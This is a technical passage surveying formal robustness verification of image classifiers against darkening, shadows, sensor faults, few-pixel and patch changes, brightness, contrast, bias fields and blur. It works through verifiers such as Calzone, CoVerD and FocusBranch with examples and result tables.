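The paper doesn't define the magnitude $e = 5/255$ that accompanies these sets. It can't be the largest allowed decrease, as it would be in a ball, because a figure in the paper puts the set's lower bound at zero intensity, and a pixel above 150/255 can't reach zero by losing 5/255. The figure describes the upper bound as "minimum darkening", and the text calls that end partial darkening, so some darkening always takes place.

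The formula most likely means that every darkened value lies in $[0, e]$. If $x_i^{\text{noise}}$ is $-1$ in the chosen channel and zero elsewhere, the coefficient for a value of 0.6 would then range from about 0.58 to 0.6. The ImageStar set, which shares an author with this work, has the same form, with values from zero to a few grey levels. Under this reading, a larger $e$ also gives a larger set, as one expects of a magnitude. If $e$ were the smallest allowed decrease, so that values lay in $[0, x_i - e]$, raising it would shrink the set. The formula alone doesn't show which reading is correct, but both exclude the original image from the set.

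Hashemi and colleagues call an output pixel robust if its label matches the original label for every image in the set, non-robust if it differs for every image, and unknown otherwise. If the set didn't exclude the original image, no pixel could be non-robust, because the original image keeps its own labels.

### Ten darkened pixels in a digit image

For example, a 28 by 28 greyscale digit might have ten selected pixels of value 0.6, which is 153 on the 0 to 255 scale, just above the threshold. Under the $[0, e]$ reading, each of these pixels can take any value in $[0, 5/255]$, or about $[0, 0.02]$, while the other 774 stay fixed, so the set has dimension 10.

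The images in this set lie between 0.58 and 0.60 from the original in L-infinity distance. Their L2 distance from the original is at least 1.84 and is greatest, at $0.6\sqrt{10} \approx 1.90$, when all ten pixels are black. An L-infinity ball around the original must therefore have a radius of at least 0.6 to contain the set. Even at radius 0.5, a classifier cannot be robust around two images with different labels, because both balls contain the uniform grey image.

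The set is tiny, however. A ball of radius about 0.01 contains it if the centre is the digit with all ten pixels at 2.5/255. An ordinary norm-ball verifier could then certify the darkened images by proving robustness on that ball and checking that its label matches that of the undarkened digit. The ball would have 784 dimensions instead of 10, so this proof could fail where a direct one succeeds, but the radius is no larger than those in common benchmarks. Darkening moves the set away from the original image, but that distance doesn't make the set hard to verify.

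The narrow range also leaves out most ways of darkening the same pixels. For example, no image in the set has any of these pixels at 0.3, which is half the original brightness. If each of the ten pixels could take any value from 0 to 0.6, the range would be 30.6 times as wide, and the narrow set would fill about one part in $10^{15}$ of the full set. The table compares these two sets with a shadow that darkens all ten pixels by the same proportion. The last column gives the number of images in each set that a file with 256 grey levels can store.

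| Set on the ten pixels | $r$ | L-infinity distance from the original | L2 distance from the original | Storable images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each pixel independently in $[0, 5/255]$ | 10 | 0.58 to 0.60 | 1.84 to 1.90 | $6^{10}$, about 60 million |
| Each pixel independently in $[0, 0.6]$ | 10 | 0 to 0.60 | 0 to 1.90 | $154^{10}$, about $7.5 \times 10^{21}$ |
| One shadow of any strength | 1 | 0 to 0.60 | 0 to 1.90 | 154 |

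The last two sets both contain the original image and extend equally far from it. They differ only in whether the pixels can vary separately. Running the network 154 times would test every storable image in the shadow set, but the independent set has too many for any computer to test.

### A shadow with one strength

A shadow over a fixed region has a simple formula. Let the mask $m$ be an image with 1 at every shaded pixel and 0 elsewhere, and let $\odot$ stand for pixel-by-pixel multiplication. Then

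$$x' = x - \lambda\,(m \odot x), \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le \lambda_{\max} \le 1.$$

Shading multiplies every pixel in the mask by $1-\lambda$. The only parameter is the strength $\lambda$, so $r = 1$ however many pixels the mask covers. When $\lambda = 0.5$, two shaded pixels at 0.6 and 0.9 drop to 0.3 and 0.45, so the second is still 1.5 times as bright as the first, whereas darkening each pixel independently could make the second darker than the first.

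This is Hashemi and colleagues' formula with a single noise image, $-m \odot x$, instead of one per pixel and channel. An ImageStar can also represent this set exactly. Gehr and colleagues verified sets of this shape in another experiment, where they moved an image along one fixed attack direction by a variable amount. These tools therefore don't require pixels to vary independently, and whoever defines the set can choose whether they do.

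If $\lambda$ can reach 1, the enclosing box of the shadow set is the full-range independent set in the table. A proof on the box can therefore fail because of images that no shadow produces, as with haze.

The narrow $[0, 5/255]$ set contains only the darkest shadows. A pixel of 0.6 has to lose about 97% of its value to enter that range. Outdoors, a shaded surface still receives light from the sky. If shade cuts the light to a tenth, the stored pixel value falls by a smaller factor, because image files compress brightness. With a typical exponent of 1/2.2, the pixel keeps $0.1^{1/2.2} \approx 35\%$ of its value and ends at about 0.21, more than ten times the upper limit of the narrow range. The shadow formula still holds after this compression, with a different $\lambda$, because scaling the light by a common factor also scales the stored values by a common factor.

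A real shadow often has a soft edge, which a mask with values between 0 and 1 can represent without raising $r$. Colour and multiple light sources may add a few parameters. Skylight is bluer than sunlight, so the three colour channels may darken by different proportions and need up to three strengths. A surface lit by several lamps can have overlapping shadows, each with its own strength. In all these cases, $r$ is the number of strengths and doesn't grow with the camera's resolution.

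The best argument for letting pixels vary independently is that nobody knows where a shadow's edge will fall. Gehr and colleagues give a similar reason for their brightening set, which they say captures scenes where only part of the image becomes brighter, for example because of shadowing. The set does include partial brightening, provided it affects only pixels already within $\delta$ of white. It contains every pattern of brightening on those pixels, but at $\delta = 0.085$ no pixel changes by more than about 22 grey levels, so the changes are faint.

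A shadow with an unknown straight edge can produce only a small fraction of the patterns that the 84-dimensional box covers. If each of the 84 eligible pixels in the handwritten 8 is either left alone or turned white, there are $2^{84}$ patterns, or about $2 \times 10^{25}$. A straight line can divide 84 points into a lit side and a shaded side in at most $84^2 - 84 + 2 = 6{,}974$ ways. One could therefore replace the box with at most 6,974 one-parameter sets and verify each separately. This would take more runs, but each would be much easier, and any failure would involve a pattern that a straight shadow can produce. Curved or broken shadows, such as those of leaves, need more sets, and with enough of them the box becomes more practical.

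### Dead sensor elements, dirt and scattered pixels

Dead sensor elements come closer than any other physical cause of darkening to setting pixels independently to values near zero. A dead element records almost no light whatever its neighbours record, and such faults can be scattered over the sensor. Restricting the perturbation to bright pixels leaves out little of the effect, because a dead element in a dark part of the scene hardly changes the image. The small range of pixel values above zero can allow for electronic noise.

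The match is weaker for colour images. In most colour cameras, each sensor element records only red, green or blue, and software fills in the other two channels from neighbouring elements. One dead element therefore removes one channel at its position and alters nearby values when the software fills them in. Blackening all three channels of an isolated pixel, as Hashemi and colleagues do, would require several elements to fail without affecting the surrounding pixels. Many cameras also replace known faulty elements with an average of their neighbours. A loss of 6% of the pixels would be extraordinary in a working camera, so the largest sets are better understood as stress tests than as models of sensor wear.

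The brightening set of Gehr and colleagues includes the opposite fault, an element stuck at full brightness, only if the affected pixel was already nearly white. The set keeps dark pixels fixed, but on a black background this fault would change the pixel by almost 1.

Dirt affects neighbouring pixels together. A speck on the lens is usually out of focus and casts a soft, partly transparent blot, while mud on a road sign hides a compact patch and replaces its colour. Mud can also make a black symbol lighter, which no darkening set allows. For $K$ dark, partly transparent spots that don't overlap, a natural model gives each its own mask and strength:

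$$x' = x - \sum_{k=1}^{K} \lambda_k\,(m_k \odot x).$$

With one mask, this model describes the shadow. With a separate single-pixel mask for each darkened pixel, it describes full-range independent darkening of a greyscale image. Five spots covering 200 pixels give $r = 5$. The model still assumes that the spots' positions and shapes are known, but the pixels under each spot change together.

Randomly scattered pixels almost never form such spots. If half the pixels in a 720 by 960 road scene are bright enough to qualify, selecting 41,472 of them darkens 12% of the eligible pixels. The chance that a given 3 by 3 block of eligible pixels goes completely dark is about $0.12^9$, or five in a billion. Even with 345,600 such blocks, fewer than one selection in 500 would contain a completely dark one. A scene with fewer bright pixels would have denser clusters, but the procedure does nothing to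 make them resemble an object or a shadow.

A segmentation network can often infer the class of an isolated dark pixel from its surroundings, but a solid patch hides the surroundings too. The network might therefore tolerate thousands of scattered dark pixels and still fail on a stain covering far fewer. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues argue that driving researchers should pay more attention to physical objects such as billboards and printed patches. Scattered darkening does not model these objects.

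Each guarantee also applies only to the pixels selected before the analysis. An image with 100 eligible pixels has about $1.7 \times 10^{13}$ possible selections of ten, and a proof for one selection doesn't extend to the others. This is acceptable for sensor faults at known positions. But dirt can land anywhere, and an adversary can pick the most damaging positions, so in these cases the perturbation set has to include the possible positions as well as the possible values.

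## Patches and few-pixel changes at unknown positions

The perturbation set for dirt or a sticker at an unknown position is a union, with one piece for each possible position. Let $\mathcal{P}$ be the list of positions, where each position $P$ is a group of pixels that might change. If those pixels can take any value, the set is

$$S(x) = \bigcup_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \{\,x' \in [0,1]^n : x'_i = x_i \text{ for every } i \notin P\,\}.$$

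Each piece of this union is a box like the ones for darkening fixed pixels, and its dimension is the number of intensities in $P$. A classifier is robust on the union only if it is robust on every piece, so the computation needed for a proof depends on both the number of pieces and their dimension.

### Counting the positions

The table gives both numbers for a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels.

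| What can change | Number of pieces | Dimension of each piece |
|---|---|---|
| Any one pixel | 784 | 1 |
| Any three pixels | 80 million | 3 |
| Any five pixels | $2.44 \times 10^{12}$ | 5 |
| Any six pixels | $3.16 \times 10^{14}$ | 6 |
| One 5 by 5 patch | 576 | 25 |
| Two 5 by 5 patches | 165,600 | up to 50 |

There are $\binom{784}{5}$ ways to choose five pixels. A 5 by 5 patch has far fewer possible positions because its top left corner determines where its other pixels are, and that corner can be in any of 24 rows and 24 columns.

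*Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) reports timings for GPUPoly, a bound-propagation verifier that runs on graphics processors. On one digit classifier, GPUPoly took about 16 milliseconds to analyse a box with 34 free pixels, and hardly longer for 41. At that speed, one processor would check all 576 patch positions in about nine seconds, but would need more than 1,200 years to check every choice of five pixels.

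Every pixel can change in at least one piece, so the enclosing box for either set is $[0,1]^n$, which contains every possible image. Verification over this box fails for any useful classifier, because such a classifier doesn't give every image the same label.

### Which set describes a sticker

A sticker or a splash of mud covers neighbouring pixels, so a patch describes it better than scattered pixels do. Pixels inside the patch can keep their original values, so the 5 by 5 set includes every sticker that fits inside a 5 by 5 square, whatever its shape or pattern. A user can also exclude positions where a sticker could not be placed. Nakagawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Verification against Adversarial Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation*, point out that the sky is one such position.

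Scattered-pixel changes model faulty sensor elements better than patches do. They let an attacker choose positions more freely but change far fewer pixels. Each 5 by 5 square contains 53,130 groups of five pixels, so the 576 squares together contain at most 31 million groups, or about one in 80,000 of all five-pixel choices. A certificate for the patch therefore guarantees little about five scattered pixels. A certificate for any 25 pixels would cover the patch, but current verifiers can handle only about six.

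### Why L0 is not a norm

Researchers usually call the scattered-pixel set an L0 ball, after the distance that counts changed pixels. L0 appears in lists of L-p norms because $\sum_i |\delta_i|^p$ approaches the number of non-zero changes as $p$ approaches zero. But it is not a true norm, because doubling a vector must double its norm, and doubling the change to a pixel does not increase the number of changed pixels. Deng, He and colleagues (2026) therefore call L0 a "pseudonorm" in *FocusBranch*.

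The difference matters to a verifier because the ball of a true norm is convex: it contains the straight line between any two of its members. For the two-pixel image $(0.6, 0.3)$ used earlier, the L0 ball of radius 1 is a cross, with one line for changes to each pixel. It contains $(1, 0.3)$ and $(0.6, 1)$ but not their midpoint $(0.8, 0.65)$, where both pixels have changed. Bound propagation and most other fast methods work with convex sets, so they must either verify each line separately or enlarge the set to include images like this midpoint.

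For colour images, some tools count changed pixels and others count changed intensities. Deng and colleagues count pixels, so changing three pixels can alter nine inputs.

### Covering designs and Calzone

In 2023 Yuval Shapira, Eran Avneri and Dana Drachsler-Cohen published Calzone, a verifier for few-pixel changes. A proof that holds when 30 pixels can change freely also covers changes to any five of those 30. To verify changes to any $t$ pixels, Calzone therefore needs a covering design, which is a collection of large blocks of pixels such that every group of $t$ pixels lies inside at least one block.

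A small example has seven pixels, of which any two may change. There are 21 pairs, but these seven blocks of three contain them all:

$$\{1,2,4\},\ \{2,3,5\},\ \{3,4,6\},\ \{4,5,7\},\ \{1,5,6\},\ \{2,6,7\},\ \{1,3,7\}.$$

Seven proofs with three free pixels can thus replace 21 proofs with two. In general, a block of $k$ pixels contains $\binom{k}{t}$ groups of $t$, so a covering with blocks of this size needs at least $\binom{n}{t}/\binom{k}{t}$ blocks. Larger blocks reduce the number of proofs but make each proof more likely to fail.

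Shapira and colleagues describe how Calzone handles this trade-off:

1. It runs GPUPoly on 400 random blocks of each size up to 99 pixels, to estimate how often a proof succeeds and how long it takes.
2. From these estimates it computes the sequence of block sizes with the lowest expected total time.
3. It runs GPUPoly on every block of the first covering.
4. When a proof fails, it covers that block with smaller blocks and tries those.
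5. If a block of only $t$ pixels still fails, it calls an exact mixed-integer solver, which returns a proof or a counterexample.

The last step makes the method complete. But good coverings are hard to construct. When $t = 5$, Calzone's coverings had on average 8.4 times as many blocks as a known lower bound, and Calzone often failed to finish a five-pixel problem within five hours.

CoVerD, a successor by Shapira and colleagues, reduces the number of blocks. Projective geometry gives coverings with very few blocks, but only for particular numbers of points. CoVerD therefore starts with a covering of more points than there are pixels, matches some of the points to the pixels and deletes the rest from every block. Deleting points 5, 6 and 7 from the example above leaves $\{1,2,4\}$, $\{1,3\}$, $\{2,3\}$ and $\{3,4\}$, along with three single points, and these blocks still contain every pair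 of the remaining four points.

In one run on a handwritten digit with $t = 4$, CoVerD started from a covering of 292,561 points with 12,720 in each block. Keeping 784 points left an average of $784 \times 12{,}720 / 292{,}561 \approx 34$ pixels per block, with 292,561 blocks to check instead of 16 billion groups of four pixels. Another covering had fewer than half as many blocks, with an average of 41 pixels, but GPUPoly succeeded on only 66% of random 41-pixel blocks, compared with 94% at 34 pixels. CoVerD therefore predicted that the smaller blocks would be faster overall. The proof took 23.5 minutes on eight graphics processors and 659,326 calls to GPUPoly, without using the exact solver.

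For robust images, CoVerD was on average 2.8 times as fast as Calzone at $t = 4$ and 5.1 times as fast at $t = 5$. It finished 73% of a harder group of five- and six-pixel problems within five hours, either by proving robustness or by finding a counterexample. Some six-pixel proofs took no more than 42 minutes.

Covering is much easier for patches, because one larger square contains several possible patch positions. A 6 by 6 square contains four positions of a 5 by 5 patch, so 144 such squares cover all 576 positions. With 8 by 8 squares, 36 are enough, but each has 64 free pixels, so its proof is more likely to fail.

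### Bounding every position at once

Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks*, compute bounds that hold for all positions together. Bound propagation repeatedly needs the minimum of a linear function $\sum_i w_i y_i$ over the perturbation set. If pixel $i$ ranges over $[a_i, b_i]$, changing it can lower the function by at most $|d_i|$, where

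$$d_i = \min\bigl(w_i(a_i - x_i),\ w_i(b_i - x_i)\bigr) \le 0.$$

When at most $t$ pixels can change, the minimum is the value at the original image plus the sum of the $t$ lowest $d_i$, so there is no need to search through the positions. Earlier work used this rule for greyscale images, and Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen extended it to colour and other input ranges.

In their example, three inputs range from $-1$ to 1 and any two can change. One unit computes $2y_1 - 3y_2 + 7y_3$, which is 3.95 on the original input $(-0.3, 0, 0.65)$. The three values of $d_i$ are $-1.4$, $-3$ and $-11.55$. Adding all three to 3.95, as one would for the enclosing box, gives a lower bound of $-12$, while adding only the lowest two gives $-10.6$. Applying the same rule throughout the small network raises the lower bound on its output from $-1$ to 0.05, which proves that the output stays positive.

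This minimum is exact for any single linear function, but the proof as a whole is not. One unit may reach its lowest value when pixels 3 and 17 change, and another when pixels 200 and 511 change. Later layers then combine bounds that no single two-pixel change can produce together. Checking each position separately avoids this.

The loss can be severe even when only one pixel changes. The table shows the results of bounding the whole union at once with $t = 1$, on the first 100 test images for each network. Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale pictures of clothing. The true number of robust images comes from Calzone.

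| Network | Robust images | Certified by the union bound alone |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 97 | 94 |
| MNIST, three smaller convolutional networks | 93 to 95 | 36 to 57 |
| MNIST, largest convolutional network | 94 | 0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, two convolutional networks | 75 and 83 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 61 | 0 |

A verifier can quickly check each pixel in turn when there are only 784 to 1,024 pieces, so there was little reason to accept this loss. The union bound is more useful inside CoVerD. GPUPoly normally lets every pixel in a block change together, although at most $t$ of them can change in the real set. With the new bound, the combined tool could prove robustness on larger blocks, so it needed fewer. On CoVerD's hardest robust cases, it was 1.24 to 7.07 times as fast, with a geometric mean of 3.16.

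Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen also derived the convex hull of the L0 ball, the smallest convex set that contains it. An image belongs to the hull if its pixels stay in range and their fractional changes add up to at most $t$, where a fraction of 1 means a pixel has moved all the way to one of its limits. The midpoint $(0.8, 0.65)$ belongs to the hull of the cross because each pixel has moved halfway to white. Dropping the limits on individual pixels hardly changes the volume in high dimensions, but it makes the bounds much worse. In the three-input example, the lower bound falls to $3.95 - 2 \times 11.55 = -19.15$, which is below even the box's $-12$. A relaxation's volume is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work in a proof.

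### Splitting the union only where a proof fails

FocusBranch can start with the whole union and divide it only when the bound is too weak. For example, it might first try to prove that the label survives any change to at most five pixels. If that fails, it can create 784 smaller problems, each of which reserves one of the five places for a particular pixel. The new bounds are tighter because that place can no longer go to a more damaging pixel. Each proof that succeeds at this stage covers all 15.5 billion five-pixel groups that contain the reserved pixel. FocusBranch can also split with covering designs, and it samples subproblems beforehand to estimate which starting point will be fastest. An exact solver handles any groups of $t$ pixels that remain.

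Deng and colleagues tested it on 13 networks with between 384 and 34,688 units. They first removed images for which an attack had already found a counterexample, so the shares below exclude those images.

| Pixels that can change | Remaining cases | Certified | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 954 | 952 | 99.8% |
| 4 | 849 | 839 | 98.8% |
| 5 | 740 | 641 | 86.6% |
| 6 | 646 | 367 | 56.8% |

CoVerD certified 100 of the 740 five-pixel cases, and its version with the union bound certified 375. Successful FocusBranch proofs took an average of 75 seconds on fully connected networks and 151 seconds on convolutional ones, on a server with four graphics processors. The comparison favours faster tools because its time limit was 30 minutes, compared with five hours in CoVerD's own experiments. Better splitting does not explain all of the gain. On convolutional networks, FocusBranch mostly used the same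 decomposition as the earlier tool, and it benefited from processing many subproblems at once.

The choice of splits did matter on one fully connected network, where FocusBranch certified 61 of 70 five-pixel cases with both ways of splitting, 56 with covering designs alone and 49 when it only reserved pixels one at a time. Network size remains a limit. Deng and colleagues tested the largest network, which has 34,688 units, on only ten images, with three changed pixels. FocusBranch certified eight of the nine remaining cases in an average of 13 minutes.

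### A group-lasso relaxation for patches

Nakagawa and colleagues also avoid listing positions, but they do it for patches. They divide the image into fixed, non-overlapping groups of pixels and let an attacker change at most $k$ groups. If $\delta_g$ is the list of changes to the pixels in group $g$, each chosen group must satisfy $\|\delta_g\|_2 \le \varepsilon$. Their method then makes two relaxations.

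The first concerns the network. A ReLU unit with input $z$ and output $y$ satisfies $y \ge 0$, $y \ge z$ and $y(y-z) = 0$. The last condition contains products of unknowns, so the method collects all such products in a matrix. It then requires this matrix only to be positive semidefinite, a convex condition that every true matrix of products meets. This allows a larger set of matrices, but solvers can optimise over it efficiently. The result is called a semidefinite relaxation.

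The second relaxation removes the choice of groups. It replaces the rule that only $k$ groups can change with a limit on the total change:

$$\sum_g \|\delta_g\|_2 \le k\varepsilon.$$

Every permitted attack meets this limit, so a proof that holds for the relaxed set also holds for every permitted attack. Statisticians use the same sum in the group lasso to favour solutions in which few groups are non-zero. The relaxed set also contains images with small changes in many groups, which no single patch could cause.

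To measure the effect of the second relaxation, Nakagawa and colleagues compared it with a solver that kept the exact choice of groups. They shrank handwritten digits to 5 by 5 pixels and used networks with two hidden layers of 5 to 20 units each. The exact version took between 6.6 and 116 seconds, and the group-lasso version took less than 0.1 seconds. On 50 images, the group-lasso bound was on average 0.34% higher than the exact one. A single L2 limit on the whole image raised the bound by 20.8%, and allowing every group to change raised it by 92.8%.

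These speed-ups are relative to the mixed-integer solver, not to checking the groups one by one. Nakagawa and colleagues describe listing locations as exponential, but for a single patch the work grows only in proportion to the number of positions. A 28 by 28 image has 196 groups of 2 by 2 pixels, few enough to check individually. The argument against listing locations is much stronger for several patches, since there are about $1.8 \times 10^{16}$ ways to choose ten of the 196 groups.

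Another test used full-size digits and allowed one 2 by 2 group of pixels to change. The smaller network had two hidden layers of 20 units, and the larger had three of 100. "Attack-trained" means training included PGD attacks.

| Network | $\varepsilon$ | Group lasso | Mixed-integer solver | CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller, ordinary training | 0.02 | 86% | 80% | 79% |
| Smaller, attack-trained | 0.10 | 91% | 70% | 47% |
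| Larger, ordinary training | 0.02 | 69% | 84% | 84% |
| Larger, attack-trained | 0.30 | 69% | 0% | 4% |

Each percentage is the share of 100 images for which a method proved that the label could not change to one chosen wrong class. Proving full robustness would require ruling out all nine wrong classes. The mixed-integer solver and CROWN, a bound-propagation method, also allowed changes across the whole image, so their lower scores partly reflect a larger perturbation set. Running CROWN separately on each of the 196 groups would have been a fairer comparison.

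The permitted changes are also much fainter than those a sticker makes. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, all four pixels in a group can change by 0.05, or about 13 grey levels. Turning four black pixels white requires $\varepsilon = 2$. The fixed grid excludes most patch positions, because a 2 by 2 square that crosses the grid lines touches two or four groups.

Allowing more groups to change accommodates patches that don't align with the grid. A 5 by 5 patch always touches nine of the 2 by 2 groups, so a certificate for ten groups covers every position of the patch, provided the change within each group is small enough. With ten groups, the group-lasso method certified 80% of images on the smaller attack-trained network, again against one wrong class. The relaxation limits only the total change, so a single group can use the whole budget of $10\varepsilon$. Also keeping the original limit of $\varepsilon$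 on each group would prevent this and give a tighter relaxation that is still convex.

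## Exposure, contrast and blur

A longer exposure or a shaken camera can change every pixel in an image, but one or two numbers can often describe the change. The perturbation set is then a single piece of very low dimension, whereas the set for a patch has a separate piece for every position.

### Brightness and contrast

The simplest of these sets adds the same offset to every pixel:

$$x'_i = x_i + \beta, \qquad -b \le \beta \le b.$$

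Multiplying every pixel by a common factor as well gives

$$x'_i = \alpha x_i + \beta.$$

A factor $\alpha$ above 1 raises the contrast by widening the differences between pixels, and a factor below 1 lowers it. Varying only the offset $\beta$ gives $r = 1$, and varying $\alpha$ and $\beta$ independently gives $r = 2$. Uniform haze is the special case $\alpha = 1-\theta$, $\beta = \theta C$.

The factor models exposure better than the offset, which researchers sometimes use instead. Doubling the exposure time doubles the light at every pixel, which multiplies every stored value by $2^{1/2.2} \approx 1.37$ under the same file compression as for shadows. A pixel at 0.1 then rises by 0.04 and a pixel at 0.6 by 0.22, whereas an offset would raise both equally.

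Contrast formulas usually scale each pixel's distance from a reference value $\mu$:

$$x'_i = \mu + c\,(x_i - \mu).$$

This is the two-parameter formula with $\alpha = c$ and $\beta = \mu(1-c)$, so only one parameter varies. DeepCert (Paterson et al.) defines contrast as $(x_i - 0.5\varepsilon)/(1-\varepsilon)$, clipped to $[0,1]$. This isn't linear in $\varepsilon$, but substituting $c = 1/(1-\varepsilon)$ gives the formula above with $\mu = 0.5$. Varying $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 0.2 therefore produces the same images as varying $c$ from 1 to 1.25. DeepCert formally verified only haze and used testing for contrast and blur, but this substitution would make its contrast set just as easy to encode.

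### A layer whose inputs are the parameters

For a fixed original image, each $x_i$ is a constant, so every altered pixel is a linear function of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. A network layer can compute such functions. For a row of four pixels, $x = (0.2, 0.8, 0.5, 0.9)$, the layer is

$$\begin{pmatrix} x'_1 \\ x'_2 \\ x'_3 \\ x'_4 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 1 \\ 0.8 & 1 \\ 0.5 & 1 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} \alpha \\ \beta \end{pmatrix}.$$

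With this layer in front, the classifier becomes a network with two inputs. If $\alpha$ ranges over $[0.9, 1.1]$ and $\beta$ independently over $[-0.1, 0.1]$, the input set is a box, so a verifier that accepts only boxes can use it. The weights of the new layer encode the dependencies between pixels, and the verifier needs no changes.

The benefit appears in the first layer of the original network. Suppose one of its units receives $z = x'_1 - x'_2 - x'_3 + x'_4$. Substituting the formulas for the pixels gives $z = -0.2\alpha$, because the offsets cancel. So $z$ stays between $-0.22$ and $-0.18$, and the unit is stable. The enclosing box gives the four pixels the separate ranges $[0.08, 0.32]$, $[0.62, 0.98]$, $[0.35, 0.65]$ and $[0.71, 1.09]$, so $z$ could lie anywhere from $-0.84$ to $0.44$, and the unit would be unstable.

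This layer's weights contain the original image, so each image needs its own modified network. For brightness, one modified network can serve every image. Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024) used such a network for an Airbus prototype in *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*. They kept the original pixels as inputs and added one input for the brightness offset. Fixing each pixel's interval to its original value gives the pure brightness set. Widening the intervals to $\pm\varepsilon$ around that value also allows independent noise in each pixel.

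Contrast doesn't allow this, because $c\,x_i$ is a product of two unknowns if both vary. Elboher and colleagues therefore built a separate network for each image and didn't combine contrast with noise. Adding noise after the contrast change would avoid the product, since $\mu + c(x_i - \mu) + n_i$ is linear in $c$ and $n_i$ when $x_i$ is fixed.

### Clipping

In the four-pixel example, the last pixel can reach 1.09, which is brighter than white. A camera would record 1. Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, include this cut-off in the new layer by using two ReLU units for each intensity $v$:

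$$\min(\max(v, 0), 1) = \mathrm{ReLU}(v) - \mathrm{ReLU}(v - 1).$$

For $v = 1.09$ the result is $1.09 - 0.09 = 1$. A photograph with 150,528 input values needs about 301,000 of these units, but most of them are stable when the range of the parameters is small. In the example, seven of the eight are stable, and only the one that caps the fourth pixel can switch. The input to the unit considered above becomes

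$$z = -0.2\alpha - \mathrm{ReLU}(0.9\alpha + \beta - 1),$$

which ranges from $-0.31$ to $-0.18$, so that unit remains stable too.

Leaving out the clipping makes the proof easier but changes what it proves. A proof that covers a pixel value of 1.09 doesn't cover the saturated image, where clipping lowers that pixel to 1 and leaves its neighbours unchanged. A counterexample may also contain intensities that no image file can store. Both problems get worse with larger brightness changes, because more pixels reach the limits.

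### Uneven illumination

A bias field is a smooth pattern that brightens some parts of an image and darkens others. It multiplies each pixel by its own factor, and neighbouring pixels have nearly equal factors. The term comes from magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), where intensity commonly varies by 10 to 20% across the image, according to *Domain-randomized deep learning for neuroimage analysis* (2025).

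One way to build such a field is to choose factors at a coarse grid of control points and interpolate between them, as in *Realistic Adversarial Data Augmentation for MR Image Segmentation* (2020). If $c_k$ is the value at control point $k$ and $\phi_k(i)$ is the fixed weight of that point at pixel $i$, then

$$x'_i = x_i \sum_k c_k\, \phi_k(i).$$

For a fixed image this is linear in the control values, so it also fits into a layer. If the factor changes evenly from $c_1$ at the left end of the four-pixel row to $c_2$ at the right, the layer is

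$$x'_1 = 0.2c_1, \quad x'_2 = 0.533c_1 + 0.267c_2, \quad x'_3 = 0.167c_1 + 0.333c_2, \quad x'_4 = 0.9c_2.$$

A 4 by 4 grid of control points has $r = 16$ at any image resolution. The grid spacing determines how closely the pixels vary together. A single control point reduces the field to the common factor $\alpha$, while one point per pixel lets every pixel vary independently.

Some bias fields aren't linear in their parameters. *Enhancing MR Image Segmentation with Realistic Adversarial Data Augmentation* (2021) interpolates between the control values and then takes the exponential at each pixel, which keeps every factor positive. A verifier would need linear bounds on each of these exponentials. Exponentiating the control values before interpolating linearly avoids this, because the field is then linear in the exponentiated values. If the control values lie between $-0.2$ and $0.2$, each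 exponentiated value lies in the interval from 0.82 to 1.22. Brückner and Lomuscio (2025) note in *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels* that verifying networks against bias fields by prepending a layer dates from 2021.

### Blur and camera shake

Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. The weights form a small grid called a kernel, and applying the same kernel at every pixel is a convolution. Brückner and Lomuscio let each entry of the kernel depend linearly on a strength $z$ between 0 and 1:

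$$K(z) = A z + B.$$

Here $B$ is the identity kernel, which leaves the image unchanged, and $A + B$ is the full blur. For a 3 by 3 camera shake along a diagonal, the full blur kernel has three entries of $1/3$ on that diagonal. The centre entry is therefore $1 - \tfrac{2}{3}z$, the other two entries on the diagonal are $\tfrac{1}{3}z$, and the remaining six are zero.

Convolution is linear in the kernel, so

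$$x' = x * K(z) = (x * A)\,z + x * B.$$

The two convolutions on the right involve only constants, and an ordinary machine learning library can compute them once for each image. The results become the weights and biases of the new layer. In the four-pixel row, averaging each pixel with its two neighbours and repeating the end pixels at the borders gives

$$x' = (0.2 + 0.2z,\ \ 0.8 - 0.3z,\ \ 0.5 + 0.233z,\ \ 0.9 - 0.133z).$$

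Blurred pixel values need no clipping, because an average of valid intensities is valid. Sharpening can push pixels past black or white because it uses negative weights.

At intermediate strengths, this formula mixes the sharp image with the fully blurred one. A camera that shakes half as far produces a shorter streak, so a proof for a nine-pixel blur at every strength doesn't automatically cover a five-pixel blur. Paterson and colleagues vary the width of a Gaussian kernel, which resembles a change of focus more closely, but the kernel's entries aren't linear in its width.

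Brückner and Lomuscio ran their method on several groups of networks with the Venus verifier. The table gives the number of problems for which it proved robustness at every strength from 0 to 1. The digit problems use three fully connected networks. ResNet18, which has 11.7 million parameters, classifies CIFAR-10 images.

| Kernel | Digits, 3 by 3 (of 45) | Digits, 9 by 9 (of 45) | ResNet18, 3 by 3 (of 50) | ResNet18, 9 by 9 (of 50) |
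|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box blur (equal weights) | 44 | 9 | 32 | 10 |
| Sharpening | 45 | 43 | 46 | 40 |
| Camera shake, 0° | 44 | 26 | 42 | 19 |
| Camera shake, 45° | 44 | 16 | 40 | 17 |
| Camera shake, 90° | 44 | 36 | 42 | 17 |
| Camera shake, 135° | 42 | 13 | 35 | 21 |

No query in the table ran out of time, so the verifier found a counterexample wherever it did not prove robustness. Some of those counterexamples may be unreadable, since a 9 by 9 box blur averages 81 pixels of a digit image that is only 28 pixels wide. The digit networks were much less robust to diagonal shake than to shake at 0° or 90°. This may be partly because nine pixels along a diagonal span about 1.4 times the distance of nine in a row, although ResNet18 shows no such pattern at that size.

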